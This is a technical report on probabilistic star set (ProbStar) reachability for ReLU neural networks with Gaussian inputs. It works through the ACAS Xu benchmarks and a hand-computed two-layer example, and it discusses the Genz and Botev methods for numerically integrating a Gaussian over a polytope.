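# Probabilistic star set reachability for neural networks with Gaussian inputs

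## Star sets and Gaussian probabilities before 2023

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods concerned with proving whether any input in a given region can make a trained network's output break a stated rule. Unlike testing, which checks individual points, verification covers the whole region at once. In 2023, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars, for problems with random inputs. A ProbStar attaches a Gaussian (normal) distribution to a set of points, so a verifier can report how probable a violation is as well as whether one exists.

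Probabilistic star set reachability combines star sets with numerical methods for computing the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities. Both existed before 2023. A star set is a representation that lets a program compute a network's exact outputs for a whole polytope of inputs, which is the region defined by such a list (like a polygon in more dimensions).

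### ReLU networks as piecewise linear maps

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the vector from the previous layer by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the activation function max(0, x).

Once we fix whether each neuron's ReLU is active (its input is at least zero) or inactive, each ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, so the whole network is a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant). With the earlier ReLUs fixed, the input to any later one is also an affine function of the network's input. Each neuron therefore puts one linear inequality on the network's input, and the inputs that produce a given activation pattern form a polytope. A *branch* is one pattern together with its polytope. The branches tile the input space, so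 the network is piecewise affine.

The safety properties in this literature are mostly linear too. The usual benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a 2 GB lookup table into 45 networks that take up 3 MB (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020, *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*). Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. Each output is the score of a possible advisory, and the network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. An output violates this property when the clear-of-conflict score is no larger than any of the other four, which gives four linear inequalities. The unsafe outputs therefore form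 a polytope, and the verifier must determine whether any input in the stated box produces an output inside it.

### Star sets and the exact ReLU step

A star set is the set of points c + Vα, where c is a fixed centre, the columns of the matrix V are directions called generators, and the *predicate variables* α satisfy linear constraints Cα ≤ d. Any bounded polytope can be written as a star set with its centre at the origin, the identity matrix as V, and the polytope's own inequalities as Cα ≤ d. Bak and Duggirala used stars in 2017 to verify large linear dynamical systems. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to ReLU networks in 2019 in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*.

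An affine layer is easy for a star. Substituting x = c + Vα into Wx + b gives

(Wc + b) + (WV)α,

which is a star with centre Wc + b and generators WV. Nothing has happened to α, so the constraints Cα ≤ d carry over untouched, and the cost is one matrix product. A polytope stored as inequalities on x itself offers no such shortcut. In the procedure that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets out, a program converts the inequalities into a list of corner points, maps every corner, and converts back. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Zonotopes, which are star sets whose constraints form a plain box, are as cheap as stars under affine maps, but they are always symmetric about their centre. As Bak and colleagues point out, no zonotope can represent a triangle. This matters because a ReLU cuts sets in two, and the pieces of a symmetric set are rarely symmetric.

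Tran and colleagues handle the ReLUs of a layer one coordinate at a time. For coordinate i, two linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) find the smallest value l and the largest value u that the coordinate takes over the star. If l ≥ 0, the star stays as it is. If u ≤ 0, the algorithm sets the coordinate to zero, by zeroing entry i of the centre and row i of V. Only when l < 0 < u does the star split:

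- The active copy gets the constraint c_i + V_i α ≥ 0, where V_i is row i of V, and keeps its centre and generators.
- The inactive copy gets the constraint c_i + V_i α ≤ 0, and the algorithm then sets its coordinate i to zero.

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a two-neuron layer. The initial star is the square of points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1. Splitting on the first coordinate leaves the right half of the square unchanged and flattens the left half onto a vertical line segment. Splitting on the second coordinate then yields four stars: a unit square, two segments, and a point at the origin. The segments and the point have no area, but their predicate variables still range over full quarters of the original square, so each star still identifies the inputs that produced it.

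Because the procedure is exact, the stars at the last layer together make up exactly the set of outputs the network can produce, with one star for each branch. A network of N neurons can yield up to 2ᴺ stars, each with at most N more constraints than the input set. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, this bound is about 10⁹⁰. In practice the count is far lower because most neurons never change sign over a small input box. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for one ACAS Xu network and a narrow encounter scenario. But a low count is not guaranteed, and in the same paper the exact method exceeded its one-hour limit on four of the five digit-recognition networks, the smallest of which had 250 neurons.

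### Avoiding the split with a triangle

The alternative in the same paper is to give up exactness and keep one star. Where a coordinate x can take either sign, the algorithm introduces a new predicate variable y to stand for ReLU(x) and constrains it by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against x, these inequalities enclose a triangle. Two of its sides are the ReLU curve, and the third is the straight line joining the ends of that curve. The triangle contains every pair the neuron can produce, plus some it cannot. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, note that no relaxation with convex linear constraints is tighter. This holds for a single neuron taken alone, but over a whole network the error from these extra pairs accumulates. The star gains at most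 one variable and three constraints per neuron, so its size grows linearly, whereas the exact method can grow exponentially. The new variables also make probabilistic analysis harder because, unlike the input variables, they have no given distribution.

An experiment in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the slack limits what can be proved. It checked the head-on property described above on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The exact star method proved 42 safe and 3 unsafe in 1,371 seconds. The triangle version took 52 seconds and proved 29 safe, leaving 13 safe networks uncertified. A zonotope method took 3 seconds and proved two safe.

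### What the tools reported

NNV, the Matlab toolbox of that paper, and nnenum, a Python tool by Stanley Bak, were the main star-based verifiers of the period. With its exact solver, NNV reports either "safe" or "unsafe" plus the set of counterexamples. Its approximate solvers can only report "safe" or "uncertain", because they enlarge the output set, and the enlargement alone may cause an overlap with the unsafe region. When the result is uncertain, NNV simulates the network on sampled inputs to look for a real violation. The nnenum entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a combination of zonotopes, triangle relaxations and parallel case splitting. Star sets were still its core method two years later, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

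Every star that the exact method produces uses the predicate variables α of the input star, because the analysis adds constraints but no new variables. Counterexample sets and ProbStars both rely on this property. To check safety, the verifier rewrites the inequalities of the unsafe region in terms of α, adds them to each output star, and uses a linear program to check whether any α satisfies all the constraints. If so, substituting all such α into the input star's centre and generators gives exactly the inputs of that branch that violate the property. For the network with 421 output stars, Tran and colleagues tested a modified property and found that 60 stars reached the unsafe region. Building the complete set of violating inputs from them took about a second.

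By 2019 a star-based verifier could return the full set of violating inputs, but its main result was still a verdict of safe or unsafe. The speed-ups that followed mostly made that verdict faster to reach. Bak and colleagues found that exploring branches depth-first solved about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu instances within ten minutes each, against about 90 for a breadth-first search. The gain came mainly from unsafe instances, where the search can stop at the first violating branch. A program that computes the probability of a violation cannot stop there, because it needs all the violating branches, or at least a bound on the probability of those it has not visited.

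### Counting violations and weighting them

Several researchers objected that a yes or no answer says too little. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, observed that it does not quantify the proportion of inputs that violate the property, and that when random noise is unbounded, an output may satisfy the property only with some probability. The problem also arises when engineers must choose between two networks that a verifier finds unsafe. As Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) noted in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, one may fail in a tiny pocket around a single counterexample and the other across wide areas. Counting violating stars, such as 60 out of 421, does not help much either, because branches differ enormously in size.

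As one remedy, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, place a grid on the input region and count the points that violate the property. Their toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1. On a grid of step 0.01, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property, a *violation rate* of 87.7%. Their exact algorithm calls an ordinary verifier twice on a region, once to look for a violating point and once for a compliant one. If it finds both, it halves the region and repeats until every piece is entirely compliant or entirely violating. They also prove that the counting problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and theorists expect no efficient algorithm for its hardest members. Deciding whether a violation exists is already NP-complete, and counting is at least as hard. For networks of realistic size, Marzari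 and colleagues use a randomised approximation.

The violation rate weights all inputs equally, so it equals the violation probability when inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, and in general only then. Suppose a network has a single input between −3 and 3 and fails whenever that input lies between 2 and 3. The violation rate is one sixth, but if the input follows a standard Gaussian cut off at ±3, the probability of failure is about 2%. If the failing interval is instead −0.5 to 0.5, the rate is still one sixth, but the probability rises to 38%. Which number matters depends on where the inputs come from. A Gaussian is the more natural model for sensor noise around a measured value, though its mean and covariance are then assumptions that need justification.

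### The probability of linear constraints under a Gaussian

If the predicate variables α follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the probability of landing in a given branch, or in the violating part of it, is the integral of the Gaussian density over the polytope Cα ≤ d. For one variable, this is a difference of two values of the normal distribution function. For independent variables in a box, it is a product of such differences. The constraints that ReLU splits add rarely form a box. Each may involve all the predicate variables, and the integral over such a polytope generally has no closed form.

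Statisticians had worked for decades on computing Gaussian probabilities numerically, independently of research on neural networks. Hothorn, Bretz and Genz, in *On Multivariate t and Gauss Probabilities in R*, call the computation "often a difficult problem" and describe a software package, mvtnorm, built on algorithms that Genz published from 1992 onwards. Those algorithms integrate a correlated Gaussian over a box. Substituting z = Cα brings a polytope Cα ≤ d into that form, because z is Gaussian with mean Cμ and covariance CΣCᵀ, and the condition z ≤ d bounds each coordinate of z separately. However, z has as many coordinates as there are constraints, possibly hundreds for a branch through a deep network. Botev's method in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016) estimates the same kind of probability by sampling from a shifted Gaussian and correcting for the shift.

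In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues analysed ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs without using stars or this integral. They start from an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the input with probability p. If the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe region, the output is safe with probability at least p. To check this, they replace each ReLU y = max(0, x) with the constraints y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, take a weighted combination of these constraints, and solve a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation over matrices) to find a small ellipsoid that must contain the outputs.

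Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method only on randomly weighted networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons and two outputs, so their results give little evidence about larger networks. The bound can also be loose regardless of the ReLUs, because the method counts everything outside the ellipsoid as unsafe. For example, if the network is the identity on two independent standard Gaussian inputs and an output is unsafe when its first coordinate exceeds 2, the true probability of safety is 97.7%. The largest circle centered on the mean that stays inside the safe region gives a lower bound of only 86.5%.

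## Attaching a Gaussian to a star set and pushing it through a ReLU network (2023)

A star-based verifier avoids the ellipsoid bound's loss of precision on the identity network because it returns the violating inputs themselves. These inputs form the half-plane where the first input exceeds 2, which has a Gaussian probability of 2.3%, the true answer. The same approach works for any ReLU network if a program can list the branches and integrate a Gaussian over each one.

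Tran, Choi and four colleagues turned this idea into a verification method in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars*, presented in May 2023 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions). They implemented the method in a tool named StarV.

### What a ProbStar contains

A *ProbStar* has four parts, which Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, writes as X = ⟨c, V, P, N⟩. The centre c, the generator matrix V and the predicate P, which stands for the constraints Cα ≤ d, make up an ordinary star set. N is a multivariate normal distribution for the predicate variables α, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The probability of the ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies the constraints:

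P(X) = P(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

This formula depends only on the constraints and the Gaussian, which determine how probable the set is. The centre and the generators determine where the set's points lie.

For random inputs in a box, with the origin as the centre and the identity matrix as V, α is the input vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs. Σ need not be diagonal, so the inputs may be correlated. There can be fewer predicate variables than inputs. For example, if the only uncertainty in a 784-pixel image is its overall brightness, V has one column of 784 entries and α is one number.

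The 2023 paper describes its input as a truncated Gaussian, which in statistics usually means a Gaussian cut off at the edge of the box and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The formula above omits the rescaling, so the whole input box has a probability slightly below 1. This *input mass* is the probability that the untruncated Gaussian falls inside the box.

Published figures for ACAS Xu confirm this reading. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, describes the inputs in those experiments as independent, each with its mean at the middle of its range and a standard deviation of one third of the half-width. Each input stays within its range with probability 0.9973, and all five do so with probability 0.9973⁵, or about 0.98657. In *StarV*, a later paper about the tool, Tran, Choi and colleagues report an input probability of 0.986574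 for the head-on property. For a related property that fixes the intruder's heading, so that only four inputs vary, they report 0.989244, which is 0.9973⁴. The probability of a violation given that the input lies in the box is the reported violation probability divided by the input probability.

### Affine layers, ReLU splits and the unsafe region

An affine layer Wx + b acts as it does on an ordinary star and leaves the Gaussian alone:

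⟨c, V, P, N⟩ becomes ⟨Wc + b, WV, P, N⟩.

Since neither P nor N changes, the probability stays the same. Pushing the Gaussian itself through the layer would be more awkward. In ACAS Xu, the first layer maps 5 inputs to 50 neurons, so the new covariance WΣWᵀ would be a 50 × 50 matrix of rank at most 5. A Gaussian with such a covariance has no density in 50 dimensions, and the ReLUs would then make the distribution non-Gaussian. A ProbStar keeps the original 5 × 5 covariance through every layer.

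If coordinate i can take either sign, a ReLU splits a ProbStar as it would an ordinary star. Write V_i again for row i of V, and M for the identity matrix with a zero in place of its i-th diagonal entry. The two pieces are:

- active: ⟨c, V, P and −V_i α ≤ c_i, N⟩
- inactive: ⟨Mc, MV, P and V_i α ≤ −c_i, N⟩

Each piece gains one inequality on α, and both keep the same Gaussian. The probabilities of the two pieces add up to the probability of the ProbStar before the split, because the two new inequalities cut its polytope along a hyperplane. Multiplying by M flattens the inactive piece in the output space but does not change its probability.

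After the last layer, each branch k has become a ProbStar with centre c_k, generators V_k and constraints C_k α ≤ d_k. Rewritten in terms of α, as in ordinary star verification, an unsafe region Gy ≤ g becomes

(GV_k) α ≤ g − Gc_k.

Antal and colleagues prove the one-row version of this rule for ordinary stars, and ProbStars inherit it unchanged. The *violation probability*, the probability that a random input leads to an output that breaks the property, is then a sum over the branches:

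P(violation) = sum over k of P(C_k α ≤ d_k and GV_k α ≤ g − Gc_k).

Every term has the form P(Cα ≤ d), so the verifier needs only one numerical routine, which integrates a Gaussian over a polytope. For ACAS Xu, each integral is over five variables, whatever the network's depth. Greater depth adds rows to C, one for each neuron that split on the way to that branch, and increases the number of branches. In this report, *full enumeration* means the procedure that keeps every branch, which Tran and colleagues call the exact method.

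### Why the branch probabilities add up

Adding the probabilities of sets is valid only if the sets do not overlap. The output sets of different branches often overlap, since two different inputs can lead to the same output. The sum is still correct because each term is the probability of a set of inputs, and the input sets of different branches do not overlap.

The branches tile the input space, so each input belongs to a single branch, except inputs that make some neuron's value exactly zero. Those satisfy both non-strict inequalities and therefore belong to two branches, but they lie on a plane in the space of α, and any plane has probability zero under a Gaussian with an invertible covariance. If an input variable is constant, its variance is zero and the covariance is not invertible, but the user can put the constant value into the centre and give that input no predicate variable.

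The branch probabilities therefore add up to the input mass. In StarV's test of the head-on property on the ACAS Xu network labelled 1-7, Tran and colleagues found 500 output sets, all of which reached the unsafe region, and a violation probability of 0.986574. The sum of the 500 separate integrals matches the input mass, which is the product of five normal probabilities, to all six digits. Goubault and colleagues quote a value of 0.976871 from the 2023 experiments on the same network and property, about 0.01 lower. The sum itself is valid, so the gap probably came from the numerical integration.

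Probabilities can be added across branches, but not necessarily across unsafe regions that overlap. For example, a rule might require clear-of-conflict to have the lowest score. The rule fails when any of the other four scores is lower, so the unsafe outputs form a union of four half-spaces, and adding their probabilities would count some inputs more than once. A simple fix is to compute the probability of the safe region, which is a single polytope, and subtract it from the input mass.

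Keeping track of inputs this way also means the verifier does not have to describe the distribution of the outputs. It can integrate over α, where the density is the original Gaussian on every branch. On one branch the output is c_k + V_k α, which has a density if V_k is square and invertible. If V_k has lower rank, as it does whenever too few neurons are active in some layer, the outputs lie on a plane, a line or a single point and have no density in the ordinary sense. A verifier that worked with the output distribution would also have to combine the contributions of branches that reach the same outputs.

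### A two-layer network worked by hand

A small example network used by Goubault and colleagues illustrates the construction. It has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Both layers have the weight matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and no bias, with a ReLU between them. The inputs are independent Gaussians centred at 0, with standard deviations 2/3 and 1/3. The goal is to find the probability that the second output, y₂, is at least 2.

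The initial ProbStar has its centre at the origin and the identity matrix as V, so α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. Its probability is 0.9973² ≈ 0.9946, which is the input mass. The first affine layer makes V equal to [[1, −1], [1, 1]], so the two neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Over the box, z₁ ranges from −3 to 3, so the first ReLU splits the set along the line x₁ = x₂. In the active half, z₂ ranges from −2 to 3, and in the inactive half from −3 to 2, so both halves split again. This gives four branches, one for each combination of signs.

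The second layer multiplies the generators by [[1, −1], [1, 1]] again. If both neurons are active, V becomes [[0, −2], [2, 0]], so y₁ = −2x₂ and y₂ = 2x₁. If only the first neuron is active, the ReLU has zeroed the second row of V, so the product is [[1, −1], [1, −1]] and both outputs equal x₁ − x₂. The other two branches are computed the same way.

| Active neurons | Inputs | Outputs (y₁, y₂) | Mass ignoring the box | Mass inside the box |
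|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | (−2x₂, 2x₁) | 0.3524 | 0.3509 |
| first only | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | (x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0.1476 | 0.1464 |
| second only | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) | 0.1476 | 0.1464 |
| neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | (0, 0) | 0.3524 | 0.3509 |
| total | | | 1.0000 | 0.9946 |

If the box is ignored, the mass of each branch can be computed from an angle. Dividing each input by its standard deviation makes the Gaussian rotationally symmetric, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 360°. Both neurons are active when x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁, and after scaling this region is a wedge whose half-angle has tangent 2. Its full angle is 126.87°, so its probability is 0.3524. Each wedge with only one active neuron has an angle of 53.13° and a probability of 0.1476. Cutting the wedges off at the sides of the box removes about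 0.0015 from each large one and 0.0012 from each small one, and the four remaining masses add up to the input mass.

The unsafe condition y₂ ≥ 2 can now go into each branch in turn:

- With both neurons active it reads 2x₁ ≥ 2, so x₁ ≥ 1. Since x₂ never leaves the range from −1 to 1, every input in the box with x₁ ≥ 1 belongs to this branch.
- With only the first active it reads x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2. In this branch x₁ is at most −x₂, which is at most 1, so the condition holds only at the corner point (1, −1).
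- With only the second active it holds only at the corner point (1, 1), by the same reasoning.
- With neither active, y₂ is 0 and the condition fails.

The violating inputs are therefore the rectangle with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The inputs are independent, so the violation probability is the product of the probabilities that x₁ and x₂ lie in these ranges. These are Φ(3) − Φ(1.5) = 0.0655, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and 0.9973, so the violation probability is 0.0653. Given that the input lies in the box, the violation probability is 0.0653/0.9946 = 0.0656.

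The corner point (1, −1) satisfies all the constraints of the branch with only the first neuron active, so a linear program would show that this branch reaches the unsafe region. An ordinary star verifier would count the branch as unsafe, even though it adds nothing to the violation probability.

The output sets also overlap in the way described above. The branch with both neurons active produces a solid pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 4), (−2, 4) and (−2, 2). The branches with one active neuron produce the line segments from the origin to (2, 2) and to (−2, 2), which are two of the pentagon's edges, and the branch with no active neuron produces the corner at the origin. A plot of the reachable outputs would show only the pentagon, even though those two edges and that corner have a total probability of 0.644, more than half of it at the origin.

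Using a different method, Goubault and colleagues bound the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 between 0.066 and 0.067, slightly above the 0.0653 computed here. They appear to count inputs outside the box as well, since the untruncated probability that x₁ ≥ 1 is 0.0668, which lies in their interval. Their result for the other output also suggests this. Inside the box, y₁ ≤ −2 holds only on the edge x₂ = 1, which has probability zero, but their lower bound on the probability that y₁ ≤ −2 is 0.00006. When inputs are distributed uniformly over the box, the two results agree. The violating rectangle covers a quarter of the box, and their interval is 0.25 to 0.251.

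The uniform case also shows that little of the construction is specific to Gaussians. The affine step, the split and the intersection don't use μ or Σ, so the four branches and the violating rectangle are the same for any input distribution. Only the final integral differs, which changes the answer from 25% to 6.5%.

### Other activation functions

The rules above apply only to activation functions that are affine on each of finitely many intervals. Tran and colleagues list four such functions for StarV's probabilistic mode: ReLU, LeakyReLU, Satlin and Satlins. LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. In the split, M has γ where it had 0, and the constraints stay the same. Because γ is not zero, the negative piece keeps its dimension. In the example above, all four branches would then have invertible generator matrices, and no probability would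 concentrate at the origin.

Satlin clips its input to [0, 1], and Satlins clips its input to [−1, 1]. Each has three pieces, so one neuron can split a ProbStar three ways. On the upper piece of Satlin the output is always 1, so the algorithm zeroes row i of V and sets entry i of the centre to 1. A layer of n such neurons can multiply the number of branches by 3ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for ReLU. Antal and colleagues describe exact splits of this kind for ordinary stars with two more functions, the hard sigmoid and the unit step. Those splits would be valid for ProbStars by the same argument, though they are not listed for StarV's probabilistic mode.

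The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is curved everywhere, so no finite set of splits makes it affine. Tracking the inputs does not help either, because the violating inputs no longer form polytopes. For example, suppose two sigmoid neurons receive α₁ and α₂, and the property fails when their outputs add up to at least 1.5. The boundary of the failing region is a curve that passes through α₁ = α₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and approaches the line α₁ = 0 at one end and α₂ = 0 at the other. The probability of that region is well defined, but it does not have the form P(Cα ≤ d).

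Ordinary star verifiers enclose the curve between straight lines. Like the triangle relaxation, this introduces variables that have no distribution. For a given input, each new variable can take any value in an interval, so the verifier can only determine which inputs might violate the property and which must.

The two-layer example shows how far apart those answers can be, even with the triangle. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −3 to 3, so the triangle allows the first ReLU's output to be as high as (z₁ + 3)/2 and the second's as high as (z₂ + 3)/2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, these bounds sum to x₁ + 3, and the relaxed network can reach y₂ ≥ 2 whenever x₁ ≥ −1, which has probability 0.929 inside the box. The lower sides of the triangle coincide with the ReLU, so the inputs that violate the property for every output the relaxation allows are exactly those that violate it in the original network, and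 they have probability 0.065. The relaxation thus places the violation probability between 0.065 and 0.929. For ReLU networks, StarV's approximate probabilistic method keeps the exact splits instead of using the triangle, and saves time by discarding branches whose probability falls below a threshold.

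## Computing the violation probability from the output sets (2023 to 2025)

StarV computes the violation probability by adding the Gaussian probabilities of the branches, each of which it estimates numerically, so the result can be wrong even when the star sets are exact. On one ACAS Xu property, StarV's estimate halved between 2023 and 2025, and a sampling check in the 2025 paper gave a value less than a twentieth of the later estimate.

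### From a branch to a standard normal

Suppose a branch has constraints Cα ≤ d, with α ~ N(μ, Σ). A change of variables removes μ and Σ. The Cholesky factorisation writes Σ as LLᵀ with L lower triangular, and α = μ + Lz then has the right distribution when the coordinates of z are independent standard normals. The constraints become

Az ≤ b, where A = CL and b = d − Cμ.

When the inputs are independent, L is diagonal and each entry of z is an input measured in standard deviations from its mean. Tran uses this form with two-sided limits, lb ≤ Cz ≤ ub, the problem Botev studies in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*.

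In the two-layer example, the standard deviations are 2/3 and 1/3, so x₁ = 2z₁/3 and x₂ = z₂/3. The branch with both neurons active requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, or, in terms of z, 2z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 and 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0. The sides of the box add further constraints.

### Genz's method: one variable at a time

Genz's 1992 method, separation of variables, starts by rotating z so that A becomes lower triangular. Rotation does not change a standard normal. After it, one constraint involves only the first variable, the next involves the first two, and so on. The algorithm then works through the variables in order:

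- It computes the interval that the constraints allow for the current variable, given the values already drawn, and records the normal probability of that interval.
- It draws a value from the normal distribution restricted to that interval, and moves on.

The product of the recorded probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the polytope's probability. Averaging many such products gives the final estimate.

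For the branch above, the rotated constraints are w₁ ≥ 0 and 3w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 0. The first constraint holds with probability 0.5. Given w₁, the second requires w₂ ≥ −0.75w₁, which has probability Φ(0.75w₁). Each draw returns 0.5 × Φ(0.75w₁), a number between 0.25 and 0.5. The average is 0.3524, which matches the value from the wedge's angle. A plain Monte Carlo draw checks whether a random point lies in the branch and returns 0 or 1, so it would need about 55 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

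The advantage of Genz's method over plain sampling is much larger for rare events. One of Botev's tests estimates the probability that five correlated variables all lie between 0.5 and 1, which is about 2.45 × 10⁻⁶. With plain sampling, an average of one draw in roughly 400,000 would fall in that region. Genz's method has a reported relative error of 0.08% with 10,000 draws.

The method's weak point is that it calculates that reported error from the spread of the estimates. Botev warns that the observed spread can be very small while the true variance is huge, because a few rare draws may account for most of the total. The order of the variables also affects the variance. *Multivariate Normal Probability* (2024) describes a heuristic by Genz and Bretz for choosing the order and a refinement by Genz and Trinh that draws variables in pairs.

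### Botev's minimax tilting

Botev keeps the sequential scheme but draws each variable from a normal with a shifted mean, then multiplies by a weight that corrects for the shift. If t is the vector of shifts and [l_k, u_k] is the interval allowed for variable k, a draw w returns exp(ψ(w; t)), where

ψ(w; t) = ½‖t‖² − w·t + sum over k of ln(Φ(u_k − t_k) − Φ(l_k − t_k)).

With t = 0 this is Genz's estimate. Botev chooses t to minimise the largest value any single draw could return, hence the name "minimax". He proves that this t is unique and that a concave optimisation finds it.

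| Test (draws) | Genz, relative error | Botev, relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, each between 0.5 and 1 (10⁴) | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 20 variables, each between 0.5 and 1 (10⁴) | 37% | 0.03% |
| 100 variables, each above −0.5 (10⁵), median of 100 cases | 1.00% | 0.17% |
| 100 variables, each above 1 (10⁵), median of 100 cases | 26% | 0.077% |

Botev's method took about 20% more time in the third of these tests. He expects it to work reliably up to about 100 variables. ACAS Xu has only five variables, and with that many both methods are accurate on problems of the kind he tested.

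The choice of t also gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability without sampling. The true probability is the average of exp(ψ(w; t)), so it cannot exceed the maximum, which the optimisation has already found. Botev obtains a lower bound from a separate optimisation over distributions with independent coordinates. For the five-variable test, the lower bound is 2.4505 × 10⁻⁶ and the upper bound is 2.48 × 10⁻⁶, about 1% apart. The gap grows in higher dimensions. In a second family of tests, it is about 9% for ten variables and a factor of ten for 250.

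The bounds can also support a statistical guarantee. Because they limit how large any draw can be, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws needed to keep the error below a chosen ε with, say, 95% confidence. For all the intervals of a verifier with 80,621 unsafe branches to hold at once with that confidence, each branch would need about four times as many draws, since the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of branches.

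### More constraints than variables

Botev assumes that the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can have at most as many rows as there are variables. A branch of an ACAS Xu network violates this assumption at the first ReLU split. The input box already puts a two-sided constraint on each of the five variables, so the first split adds a sixth row, and each later split adds another. *Multivariate Normal Probability* excludes this hard case, which needs Markov chain Monte Carlo combined with numerical integration.

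Using the constraint values Cα as coordinates does not help by itself, because their covariance matrix has one row for each constraint but rank at most five. *Truncated Multivariate Student & Normal Toolbox* (Botev, 2016) documents that the software for Botev's method takes a covariance matrix as input. Factoring a covariance matrix with more rows than its rank produces zeros on the diagonal, and the interval formulas divide by these entries.

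How StarV handles the extra rows is unclear. Tran defines C as an m × k matrix with no condition on m and k, and the 2025 tool paper by Tran and colleagues does not describe StarV's integration routine.

Genz's scheme can be modified to handle the extra rows. Every row beyond the fifth can go into the interval for the last variable, which becomes the intersection of several intervals. If the intersection is empty, the draw returns zero. In the two-layer example with the box included, z₁ lies between −3 and 3, and z₂ must satisfy −3 ≤ z₂ ≤ 3 and −2z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ 2z₁. When z₁ is negative, no z₂ qualifies, so half the draws return zero, but the average is still the correct 0.3509. For a thin polytope with dozens of constraints, nearly all draws might return zero, and a batch of only zeros would give an estimated error of zero.

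Other samplers avoid the sequential scheme. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) estimates the probabilities of six randomly chosen ACAS Xu activation patterns by adapting its sampling distribution as it runs. This approach suits activation patterns because their polytopes are convex, so the input distribution restricted to one of them has a single peak.

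Botev's upper bound could turn StarV's result into an enclosure for polytopes that meet his assumption. Summing the upper bounds over all unsafe branches, and separately the lower bounds, would give an interval guaranteed to contain the violation probability, up to floating-point rounding. For real branches, a crude fix is to delete constraints until five independent ones remain. This only enlarges the polytope, so the upper bound stays valid, but it may be very loose because a polytope defined by forty inequalities can be far smaller than one defined by five of them.

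A better fix is probably to apply the same idea to the modified scheme with intersected intervals. An average still cannot exceed a maximum, and the function to maximise is still concave in w, so a solver could find its maximum reliably. The lower bound needs a different method, because Botev's version requires a square matrix A. When the inputs are independent, any box inside the polytope would give a lower bound, since the box's probability is a product of five differences of normal distribution functions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls exact calculation of the probability intractable and builds its guaranteed ranges from boxes of this kind.

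StarV prints a lower and an upper bound for the violation probability. Under full enumeration the two are identical to the last digit because no branch is left out. Neither accounts for error in the integrals, so the bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

### What the reported number covers

StarV does not rescale the Gaussian so that its probability inside the input box is 1. If a network with five varying inputs violates its property everywhere in the box, StarV therefore computes a violation probability of 0.98657, the probability mass inside the box, instead of 1.

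The tool paper also lists a minimum and a maximum violation probability "over the infinite input space". The analysis covers only the box, so it doesn't determine whether inputs outside the box violate the output condition. The minimum assumes that none of them do, so it equals the violation probability inside the box. The maximum assumes that all of them do, which adds the probability of an input outside the box, 1 − 0.98657 = 0.01343. For property 2 on network 1-6, the minimum is 0.00000907 and the maximum is 0.0134354. The maximum is almost 1,500 times the minimum because nearly all of it comes from inputs outside the box.

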